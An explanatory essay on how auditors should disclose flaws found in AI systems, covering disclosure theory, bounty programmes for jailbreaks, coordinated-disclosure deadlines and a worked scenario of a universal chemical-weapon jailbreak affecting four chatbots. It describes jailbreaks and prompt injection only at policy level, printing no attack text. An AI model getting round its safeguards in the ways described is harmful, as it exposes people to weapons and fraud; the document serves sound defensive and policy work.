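| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | The overall result: the safeguards failed in three ways |
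| High | Low | Military | The marking guide for the weapons questions |
| High | High | Information sharing | The three phrasings that get past the filter |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that people sometimes talk chatbots out of refusing |

Sharing the phrasings only with people who can fix the fault works when the auditor knows who those people are and can reach them. Swire argues that open disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can warn them without also informing attackers, and when no central authority can make them act.

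Some security practitioners thought the comparison with physical defences was wrong. Aitel (2004), from the security company Immunity, objected that people notice when someone steals their chair but often don't know that someone has hacked them. A defender who keeps a flaw secret may therefore not know whether an attacker has already found it, though this doesn't refute Swire's point about repeated attacks.

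A company may also have competitive reasons for secrecy. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates these from security reasons, much as this audit separates trade secrets from security secrets. In the 2001 draft, he predicted that companies with monopoly power would hide more than is good for society.

### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of harm on every day that attackers know about it and nobody has fixed it. Attackers working unaided have a 1 percent chance of finding it each day. If an auditor publishes the flaw, they all know at once. If the auditor tells only the developer, who fixes it after T days, the expected harm is

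H = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

where r is the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw, here 0.01. The part after the minus sign is the expected number of days on which attackers don't yet know. For a 30-day fix that is 25.9 days, so the expected harm is 30 − 25.9, or about 4 units.

| What happens | Expected harm | Assumption that decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor publishes at once, and the developer fixes the flaw in 10 days | 10 | Publicity makes the developer work faster |
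| The auditor tells the developer privately, and it fixes the flaw in 30 days | About 4 | Attackers are slow to find the flaw |
| The auditor tells the developer privately, and it does nothing for a year | About 268 | The developer won't act without pressure |
| Nobody can fix the flaw | About 100 more if the auditor publishes than if it stays silent | Users can't protect themselves |

**How fast attackers find flaws.** With these fix times, private notice is better than immediate publication only if attackers find flaws slowly. At a discovery rate of about 3 percent a day, a private 30-day fix comes to the same 10 units as immediate publication, and above that rate the auditor should publish at once. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which software companies disclose flaws by releasing updates and users decide whether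 installing them is worth the trouble. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes a hacker little effort.

AI has probably made searching for flaws much easier. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. Attackers can use such models too, so 1 percent a day may be too low for many ordinary software bugs. Nobody has a comparable estimate for flaws in chatbots.

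Attackers may also know about the flaw before the auditor does. Before Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the trick that made ChatGPT produce training data, for example, several people had already found it. If the chance that attackers already know is more than about 23 percent, publishing at once again does less harm than waiting 30 days. But as Aitel's objection implies, an auditor can rarely estimate that chance with any confidence.

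When a developer ignores a private warning for a year, the expected harm is more than 60 times as high as when the warning leads to a fix in 30 days. Even if developers ignored only one private warning in 40, warning them privately would lead to slightly more harm on average than publishing every time.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study how a public body can use the threat of publication to prevent this. In their model, a software company chooses when to release a fix, and the public body chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The company usually takes longer than would be best for society, since its customers bear part of the harm, but the public body can hurry it by shortening the period of secrecy. Arora and colleagues also found that giving a company more time doesn't always lead to a better fix. In the simple model above,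 if the auditor publishes after 90 days without a fix and the publicity then produces one in 10 days, the expected harm falls from 268 units to about 41. It falls further if the threat makes the developer fix the flaw before the deadline.

**Whether users can protect themselves.** When nobody can fix the flaw, silence prevents about 100 units of harm, because attackers take 100 days on average to find the flaw without help. But a public warning might let users avoid some of the harm, perhaps by no longer relying on the system for important decisions. Over the first year, publishing does less harm than silence if the warning prevents more than about 27 percent of the harm. Over ten years, the threshold falls to about 3 percent, because silence still delays attackers by only about 100 days, while the warning keeps protecting users.

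Arora and colleagues found that when some users can protect themselves after a warning, the others may end up worse off, and total harm can then rise. For example, a bank might respond to a warning about faked voices by adding another security check, while a small shop keeps trusting the voices it hears on the phone.

In the model, harm builds up steadily and stops when the developer fixes the flaw. That describes fraud reasonably well, but not a biological weapon, which could cause enormous harm in a single use. Fixing the chatbot also does nothing about instructions that someone has already copied. An auditor should therefore be much more reluctant to publish details of a flaw that could help someone build such a weapon, even if the developer is slow to fix it.

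There is some evidence that publishing flaws in ordinary software helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This comparison doesn't settle whether the resulting fixes were worth the harm.

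### Why AI may be harder to fix than software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying the rules of software security to AI without checking that the reasons for them still apply. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, its text-writing model, for fear of misuse. Critics argued that bad actors would build their own version anyway and that researchers needed access to prepare defences. These arguments came largely from debates about software flaws.

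Disclosure suits software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it easily. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields have fewer of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, whose background was in computer security, irresponsible.

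Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the master key, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. A program that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. An attacker with the detector could also test fakes against it. When the researchers behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect.

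Publication most helps people who have enough skill to use a finding but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". It differs for each part of a report. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while a new scientific idea may help a capable group that was already close to having it. Even if hostile governments already know about a flaw, many weaker attackers may not, so publishing it could still help them.

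Researchers sometimes justify publishing a weakness by saying that another team will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it, and they recommend asking instead what the whole field should do. They treat discovery by attackers differently, because it would happen whatever researchers agreed to do.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security. But they were considering research papers, and they left out benefits of openness other than security, such as holding AI companies to account. An audit finding about one company's chatbot can be easier to respond to than a new technique for faking voices, because the company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can change the filter for every customer at once.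 By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, that puts it in a better position than a software company, which has to wait for customers to install an update.

A developer can't repair copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so a published way past the safeguards will work on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them. Even on the developer's own servers, blocking specific phrasings may leave the underlying weakness in place. An auditor therefore needs to know what kind of repair is possible before deciding how much to publish.

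### A study in which secrecy helped

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (AAMAS 2026), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum reported a case in which even a very general disclosure helps an attacker. They ran nine attacks on image-recognition programs, using 181 models in total. Each attack changes a picture in ways that people can't see but that cause the program to misidentify it.

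The attacker in this study can't see inside the target model or practise on it, so it develops altered pictures on a stand-in model and then tries them once on the target. The attacks worked better when the stand-in and the target either both had defences against altered pictures or both had none. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, attacks developed on undefended models raised the error rate of defended targets by 2.5 percentage points on average, while attacks developed on defended models raised it by 8.1 points. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has any defence, even without knowing which one.

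The full version by Fenaux and colleagues gives results for each attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average error rate without any attack was about 24 percent for undefended models and 28 percent for defended ones.

| Attacker's stand-in | Error rate of undefended target | Error rate of defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

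If the defender announces its choice, it should choose a defended model. The attacker will then use a defended stand-in, and the error rate will be 36.41 percent. If neither side knows the other's choice, the defender does slightly better by being unpredictable. Its best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.53 percent of the time. Whichever stand-in the attacker uses, the average error rate is then

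0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07 percent

Secrecy helps the defender by 0.34 percentage points, or about one picture in 300. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two sets of pictures. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not help on CIFAR-10.

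The result is a counterexample to the idea that secrecy never helps, but it is weak evidence for keeping audits secret. The effects are small, and the study covers only image classifiers. In Swire's terms, the study measures the help to attackers, but its rules exclude any help to defenders. An open defender has to commit to one choice, and nobody in the game reads the announcement and suggests a better defence.

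The defender also benefits only if it actually leaves its model undefended some of the time. Few developers could justify that to their customers, and an attacker who assumes a serious company always uses defences would already choose the right stand-in. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several good defences would be a more promising way to be unpredictable.

The defender could even publish its best odds without losing anything, because at those odds the attacker gets the same result from either stand-in. It would have to hide only which model it was using at the time, much as Kerckhoffs advised publishing the cipher and hiding the key.

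### Do developers act on what auditors find?

In the simple model, private notice is the better choice only if developers nearly always respond. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence that they do. It covers 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, with 1,120 separate findings in total.

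The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that could pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

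The 86 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of problems that companies ignored. A response counted only if the company described it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention or crediting a critic. The two government institutes have found problems that developers repaired before release, and some of that work may never appear in a public document. The figure also suggests that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone has fixed a problem.

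It also weakens the argument that publication pressures companies to fix problems. All 154 findings came from published reports, yet publicity didn't produce a documented response. The simple model assumes that publishing leads to a fix in 10 days. If it leads to no fix, publishing details does far more harm than the 10 units in the table. A public report probably puts more pressure on a company when a regulator or large customer is ready to act on it.

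### Thousands of flaws, 217 recorded fixes

Some flaws remain open because nobody has time to deal with them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws directly to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and keeps a public ledger of those flaws. They are in ordinary software, not AI systems, but the ledger shows in unusual detail what happens after someone reports a flaw.

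Openwall (2026) recorded the ledger as of 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97 of those flaws, about 6 percent. By 2 November the numbers were much larger, according to the ledger and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
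| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly including false alarms | 3,225 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports criticism from the security firm VulnCheck. The firm calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

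Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the problem look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Anthropic had reported only about 5,100 of the findings, and about 4 percent of those had been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's figures and found that part of the criticism was based on a misreading of those figures. He also notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own software and repairs it quietly, the ledger won't include it.

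Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 2 November totals for reports to maintainers were lower than October's because the company had stopped counting the many duplicates it found and some withdrawn findings. The true number of fixes could be higher than 217, since maintainers may release a fix without announcing it. Even so, 4 percent is very low, and the share was higher in May.

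At least two bottlenecks delay fixes. In October, Anthropic said its main limit was the number of people available to check findings. It had been able to review only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had. The maintainers then have to understand each report and write a fix. Reporting flaws faster helps with neither problem, and sending unchecked reports moves some of the checking to the maintainers.

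If Anthropic published every flaw immediately, it couldn't expect the 10-day fixes in the simple model. A maintainer with 40 open reports can't fix them all faster just because attackers are reading them too. Delaying publication may be justified in this case, even though the fixes are slow, as long as somebody is working through the list. A company that has the staff to fix a flaw but assigns them to a new product has a much weaker case for delay.

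The ledger also shows that an organisation can disclose that a flaw exists without revealing its details. According to Openwall, the ledger gives each report an identifier but doesn't name the project or the type of bug until the project has fixed the bug. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, so anyone can later check the full details against what it recorded at the time. The public can count the unfixed flaws and criticise the delay, while an attacker learns almost nothing about where to look. An AI auditor could do the same with findings about chatbots.

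### When the "attacker" is an applicant

Banks, employers and governments often give a different reason for keeping a scoring program secret. If people knew how the program worked, they could change their answers to get a better score. The "attacker" here is a loan applicant or benefits recipient, and the supposed harm is that the program would make more mistakes.

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a disclosed algorithm in far fewer situations than the organisations using it claim. In their view, the risk depends on how closely the information in the score is tied to what the organisation wants to know, how easily people can change that information, and whether the change would lead to a wrong decision. They consider secrecy justified only if people can easily change the information and the program would then misjudge them.

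Consider a benefits office that uses a score to decide whose claims to investigate.

| Information in the score | Can a person change it after reading the rules? | Would the decision then be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, taken from the population register | No | No change is possible |
| Hours spent looking for work, as the person reports them | Yes, by lying | Yes, unless the office checks |
| Unpaid debts, taken from official records | Yes, by paying them | Probably not, since the person's finances really have improved |
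| Number of emails sent to the office | Yes, at almost no cost | Perhaps, but the number was a poor sign of fraud to begin with |

People can't change their age or birthplace to improve a score, so publishing the weight that a program gives to either one doesn't let anyone game it, as long as the office gets the information from a reliable record. But claimants can change what they report about themselves. If they learn that the program flags people for investigation when they report fewer than ten hours of job-seeking a week, some will report eleven. The office could keep the threshold secret, but it could also ask for evidence, which would catch even people who lied without knowing the threshold.

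Age, sex and origin are also the traits on which people most often suspect a program of discriminating. So in many cases an organisation can reveal how its program uses these traits, which is what the public has most reason to examine, without making the program easier to game.

A better argument for hiding fixed traits concerns deterrence rather than false answers. A man of 55 can't change his age, but if he learns that the program hardly ever selects men over 50 for investigation, he may decide it is safe to cheat. The office can deal with this by also investigating some people at random, so that nobody can be sure of escaping. Random checks would also let the office test whether its score works.

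Secrecy may also last longer against applicants than against hackers. Someone who applies for a mortgage once can't test the bank's program with a thousand variations, so they are closer to Swire's first trespasser. But a broker who handles hundreds of applications can learn what works and charge customers for the advice. Secrecy would then mainly disadvantage people who can't afford a broker.

### SyRI and Rotterdam

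The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies, to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It did not publish SyRI's risk model or indicators, on the ground that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. Civil rights groups challenged SyRI, and the District Court of The Hague ruled against the government on 5 February 2020.

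The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because it was too opaque and too hard to check. The government also hadn't given the judges enough information to verify its description of the system. Fear of gaming can't explain that, because judges can examine a risk model in confidence without revealing it to people who might game it. Another possible explanation, from Swire's 2001 draft, is that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society because they face no competition.

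Some of SyRI's indicators may have been easy to game. The government kept all of them secret, so the public couldn't tell those from indicators that nobody could have changed.

Rotterdam's welfare model gives a better idea of what such a system can contain. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to help decide which of about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and published a detailed analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, children, knowledge of Dutch, how often the person had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

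The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. People can't change most of these traits to avoid an investigation, and learning Dutch for that purpose would hardly harm the city. A person could send fewer emails, but the city would have to show that emails were related to fraud before it could claim to have lost a useful indicator.

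Rotterdam had stopped using the model about two years before the journalists published their analysis, so nobody could use the analysis to game the model and avoid an investigation. But the delay also meant that the people the city had investigated learned how the model had scored them only after it was no longer in use.

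## Who should be told about a flaw, and how soon?

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually first tell the people who can fix it, then tell the public after an agreed time. They call this coordinated disclosure. That time has usually been 90 days, but AI now finds flaws so quickly that some organisations are cutting it to 30. AI audits can borrow much of this procedure, but it works best when somebody can repair the product completely, and often nobody can do that for an AI model.

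### How it works for software

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what the company does when its models find flaws in other people's software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the steps are:

1. A human researcher confirms the flaw, and Anthropic reports it to whoever maintains the software, with a suggested fix if it has one.
2. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.
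3. Anthropic publishes after 30 days if the flaw is serious and after 45 days if it isn't, even if there is no fix. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days.
4. If a fix comes out, Anthropic usually waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
5. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It reviews a report, contacts the affected companies and can give the flaw a public identification number, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one.

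Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given companies 90 days to fix a flaw, and users another 30 days to install the fix, before publishing the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team is shortening the deadline because attackers with language models are more likely to find the same flaw during the 90 days and can work out what a fix repairs almost as soon as it appears. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). The change fits the simple model of disclosure above, in which a long private period makes less sense the faster attackers find flaws.

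Silvanovich also considers the extra 30 days after a fix pointless, because they give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has kept a similar waiting period. This delay probably still holds back attackers who don't have good AI tools, but it gives users little protection from those who do.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of making it (Willis, 2025). It names the company, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details.

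### Where AI flaws fit badly

A deadline is useful because it pushes a company to release a fix. But some AI developers say that certain flaws can't be fixed, especially jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote Google as warning that a full fix for jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a developer can often block a known jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it.

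It is also harder to tell whether a fix has worked. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a flaw may appear in only some conversations. If it appears in 5 percent of them, a developer who tries ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer would need 59 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. An auditor who reports an AI flaw should therefore state how often it appears and repeat the measurement after the fix.

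Many jailbreaks work on more than one developer's model, so the auditor may have to warn several companies. Even if they are all told, they may not tell the public at the same time. In late July, Irregular informed the affected developers about the breaches in its tests. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) points out that four companies then announced what was largely a single problem at four different times. A common deadline would have prevented these staggered announcements.

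If a model's weights are already public, no deadline can bring a complete fix, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

### One report for every developer

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors that proposes a four-part system for reporting AI flaws.

The person who finds a flaw fills in one standard report form. It records the system, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy that the behaviour violates. For harmful outputs, it also includes statistics on how often they appear.

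A **safe harbour** is a developer's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. Many developers' terms forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection and, if read strictly, would forbid much ordinary testing. Under the proposed safe harbour, a developer would publish rules for testers and promise not to sue anyone unless there was evidence that they had broken them.

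**Flaw bounties.** Software companies often pay outsiders who report security holes. Longpre and Appel want AI developers to pay for reports of other flaws too, including safety and trustworthiness problems.

A central Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report of a flaw to everyone who needs it, including the suppliers of training data, the developers, the companies that host the model or build apps on it, and government agencies. It would also decide when the public should know and handle requests for more time.

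*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations may need a day or more just to fill in the forms.

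FLARE-AI is a free tool that turns one form, with only six required answers, into a report that many organisations can process. When it came out in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few of those organisations. One reporting route leads to the CERT Coordination Center. Experts there review each report and contact the affected companies if they think the flaw warrants it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

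A central list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, and lets the reporter choose who receives each one. But every recipient keeps a copy, so a working jailbreak sent to 12 organisations could leak from any of them. For the most dangerous flaws, the reporter should probably send the details only to those who can fix them, and tell the others only that the flaw exists.

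### What developers agree to hear about

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from the market lists of the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent paid for reports, and another 16 percent accepted them without paying. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48, or 18 percent of all the companies, mentioned AI flaws.

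The researchers sorted the companies by how they treat such flaws:

- 46 gave some guidance on reporting them, though not all of these companies paid for the reports.
- 115 had a policy or contact address but did not mention AI flaws.
- 103 either rejected AI flaws or had no channel for reporting anything.

The next table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw. The numbers are small because most policies aren't that detailed.

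| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were much more willing to hear how someone could copy their model than how someone could get harmful help from it. Model extraction mostly threatens a trade secret, while a jailbreak can endanger people who have never used the product. One of Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session, which makes sense if the user is the person at risk but much less if the user wants to hurt somebody else.

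The study covers policies up to August 2025. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, for example, had such a policy but had fixed AI flaws in its coding tool. About 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws offered safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of the others.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find a jailbreak for weapons questions have no safe way to report it unless they join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both have tested safeguards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. The evidence included a redacted answer about building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper emailed the company's address for reporting such problems and got only an automated reply.

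Researchers have these routes at the leading developers:

| Route | Who can use it | Payment | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without permission, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Nothing about the findings, under the terms of April 2026 |
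| Anthropic, cyberattack jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
| Google, feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None | No agreement on disclosure |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* contain the two secrecy rules. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for its bio programme and made the programme permanent, but kept the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) had opened a separate public programme in March that pays for other safety problems, such as hidden text that makes a user's AI agent leak private data, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI pays more for conventional security holes, up to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

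Google provides buttons for marking an answer as unsafe. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found no way to describe the method that produced the answer and received no acknowledgement. Google has said it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields.

The criticism is slightly too strong, because a researcher can also report a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center. But the developer doesn't have to respond, and the researcher may have broken the developer's terms of use just by asking harmful questions. If the developer's security policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not apply.

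Anthropic's cyberattack programme is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Researchers sign no secrecy agreement and may warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure, after the US government made the company withdraw Fable 5 over its cyberattack abilities. Anthropic also has a good reason to be stricter about biology, where a single misuse could be catastrophic. That risk justifies hiding the prompts and answers, but not the fact that somebody broke the safeguards or how long the company took to repair them.

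The developers also judge for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, and have an interest in calling it minor. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks that would make such judgements easier to compare. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which can go up if no fix is expected but can't go down.

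Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose secrecy agreements that cover only prompts and harmful answers and let researchers warn governments and other developers. They also want an independent clearing house to grade jailbreaks, inform every affected developer at once, and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center opened.

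### An auditor's own rules

An auditor doesn't have to wait for developers to agree on a system. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a policy in August 2026 that divides flaws into two groups. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires auditors to have such a policy. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a flaw that can be reproduced is a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

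- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most of these flaws are conventional security holes, but a few severe safeguard weaknesses also qualify, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and the public no more than 60 days later. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may warn their developers too, though it doesn't promise to.

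All other problems, such as flattery, manipulation or bad responses to users in a mental health crisis, count as behavioural flaws. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot flatters people, publishing the flaw at once may help customers choose a safer product and gives attackers almost nothing they can use.

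The condition that a fix be feasible is the most open to dispute. It makes sense not to set a deadline that will pass with a dangerous flaw still unfixed. But a developer can avoid the 60-day limit by persuading Transluce that a jailbreak can't be fixed, and Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. An auditor could avoid this problem by keeping the deadline for announcing that the flaw exists and applying the feasibility test only to disclosing the details.

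The policy allows exceptions:

- **Information hazards**, which are true information whose spread could cause harm. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. This applies especially to models with public weights, which nobody can fully repair.
- **Test integrity.** It may keep back some of the inputs that exposed a flaw, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the whole problem.
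- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** A contract that gives Transluce special access may prevent it from following its own policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove sensitive personal information.

Refusing to warn an uncooperative developer gives it a reason to treat researchers better, but its customers bear some of the risk. If the flaw is a serious security hole, the auditor could protect them by reporting it through a coordinator instead. The exception for contracts is a bigger weakness, because auditors with deep access are the most likely both to find a serious flaw and to have signed an agreement that stops them from warning anyone else.

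### One flaw in four models

Suppose an auditor discovers a jailbreak that makes four chatbots give useful help with a chemical weapon. Developers A, B and C run their models on their own servers, while developer D has published its model's weights. The auditor used ordinary customer accounts, so no contract prevents it from warning all four. The auditor has 40 versions of the jailbreak and follows Transluce's 60-day limit along with some of the software rules above.

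| Day | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developers A, B, C and D, and a government AI security institute | 30 versions of the jailbreak for the developers, how often they work, and the deadline; only a summary for the institute |
| 7 | The public | That four developers have received a report of a serious flaw, and when the deadline is |
| 7 | The main companies that run D's model for customers | Enough detail to build a filter |
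| 15 | A coordinator | That developer C has not answered |
| 60 | The public | Which models had the flaw, its general kind, how often it worked, and who has fixed it |
| Never | The public | The 40 versions and the chatbots' harmful answers |

The auditor tells all four developers about the flaw on the same day, so that none reveals it while the others are still exposed. The auditor doesn't send the developers the harmful answers, since their engineers can reproduce the flaw without seeing them. Unlike Project Zero's, the first public notice doesn't name the developers, because naming them would show attackers where to start.

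On day 20, developer A reports that it has fixed the flaw. None of the 30 versions works any more, but 6 of the 10 that the auditor kept back still do. A has blocked the examples without fixing the underlying weakness, so the auditor sends A the results and asks it to try again. B makes a better repair by day 35, and none of the reserved versions works on its model. Because B changes the model on its own servers, attackers don't get an update to take apart, as they would with ordinary software.

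C still hasn't answered by day 60, even though the coordinator tried to reach it. The auditor publishes anyway and reports that C's model remains vulnerable. It withholds the jailbreak, because C's silence suggests that publishing it as punishment would help attackers without producing a fix. If C had been working on a repair, the auditor could have given it another 14 days. If criminals had started using the jailbreak on day 25, the auditor would have cut the deadline to 7 days and warned users sooner.

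D can train its next version to resist the jailbreak, and companies that run the current one can add filters. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a filter, so the jailbreak will keep working on those copies even after A, B and C have fixed their models. The auditor therefore never publishes the jailbreak.

The auditor would handle a behavioural flaw differently. If the same four chatbots agreed with users who wrongly believed they didn't need their medicine, keeping this secret would protect nobody. The auditor could give the developers a few days to check the results and then publish them with examples, so that patients and doctors would know not to rely on the chatbots' advice.

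## What should a public audit report leave out?

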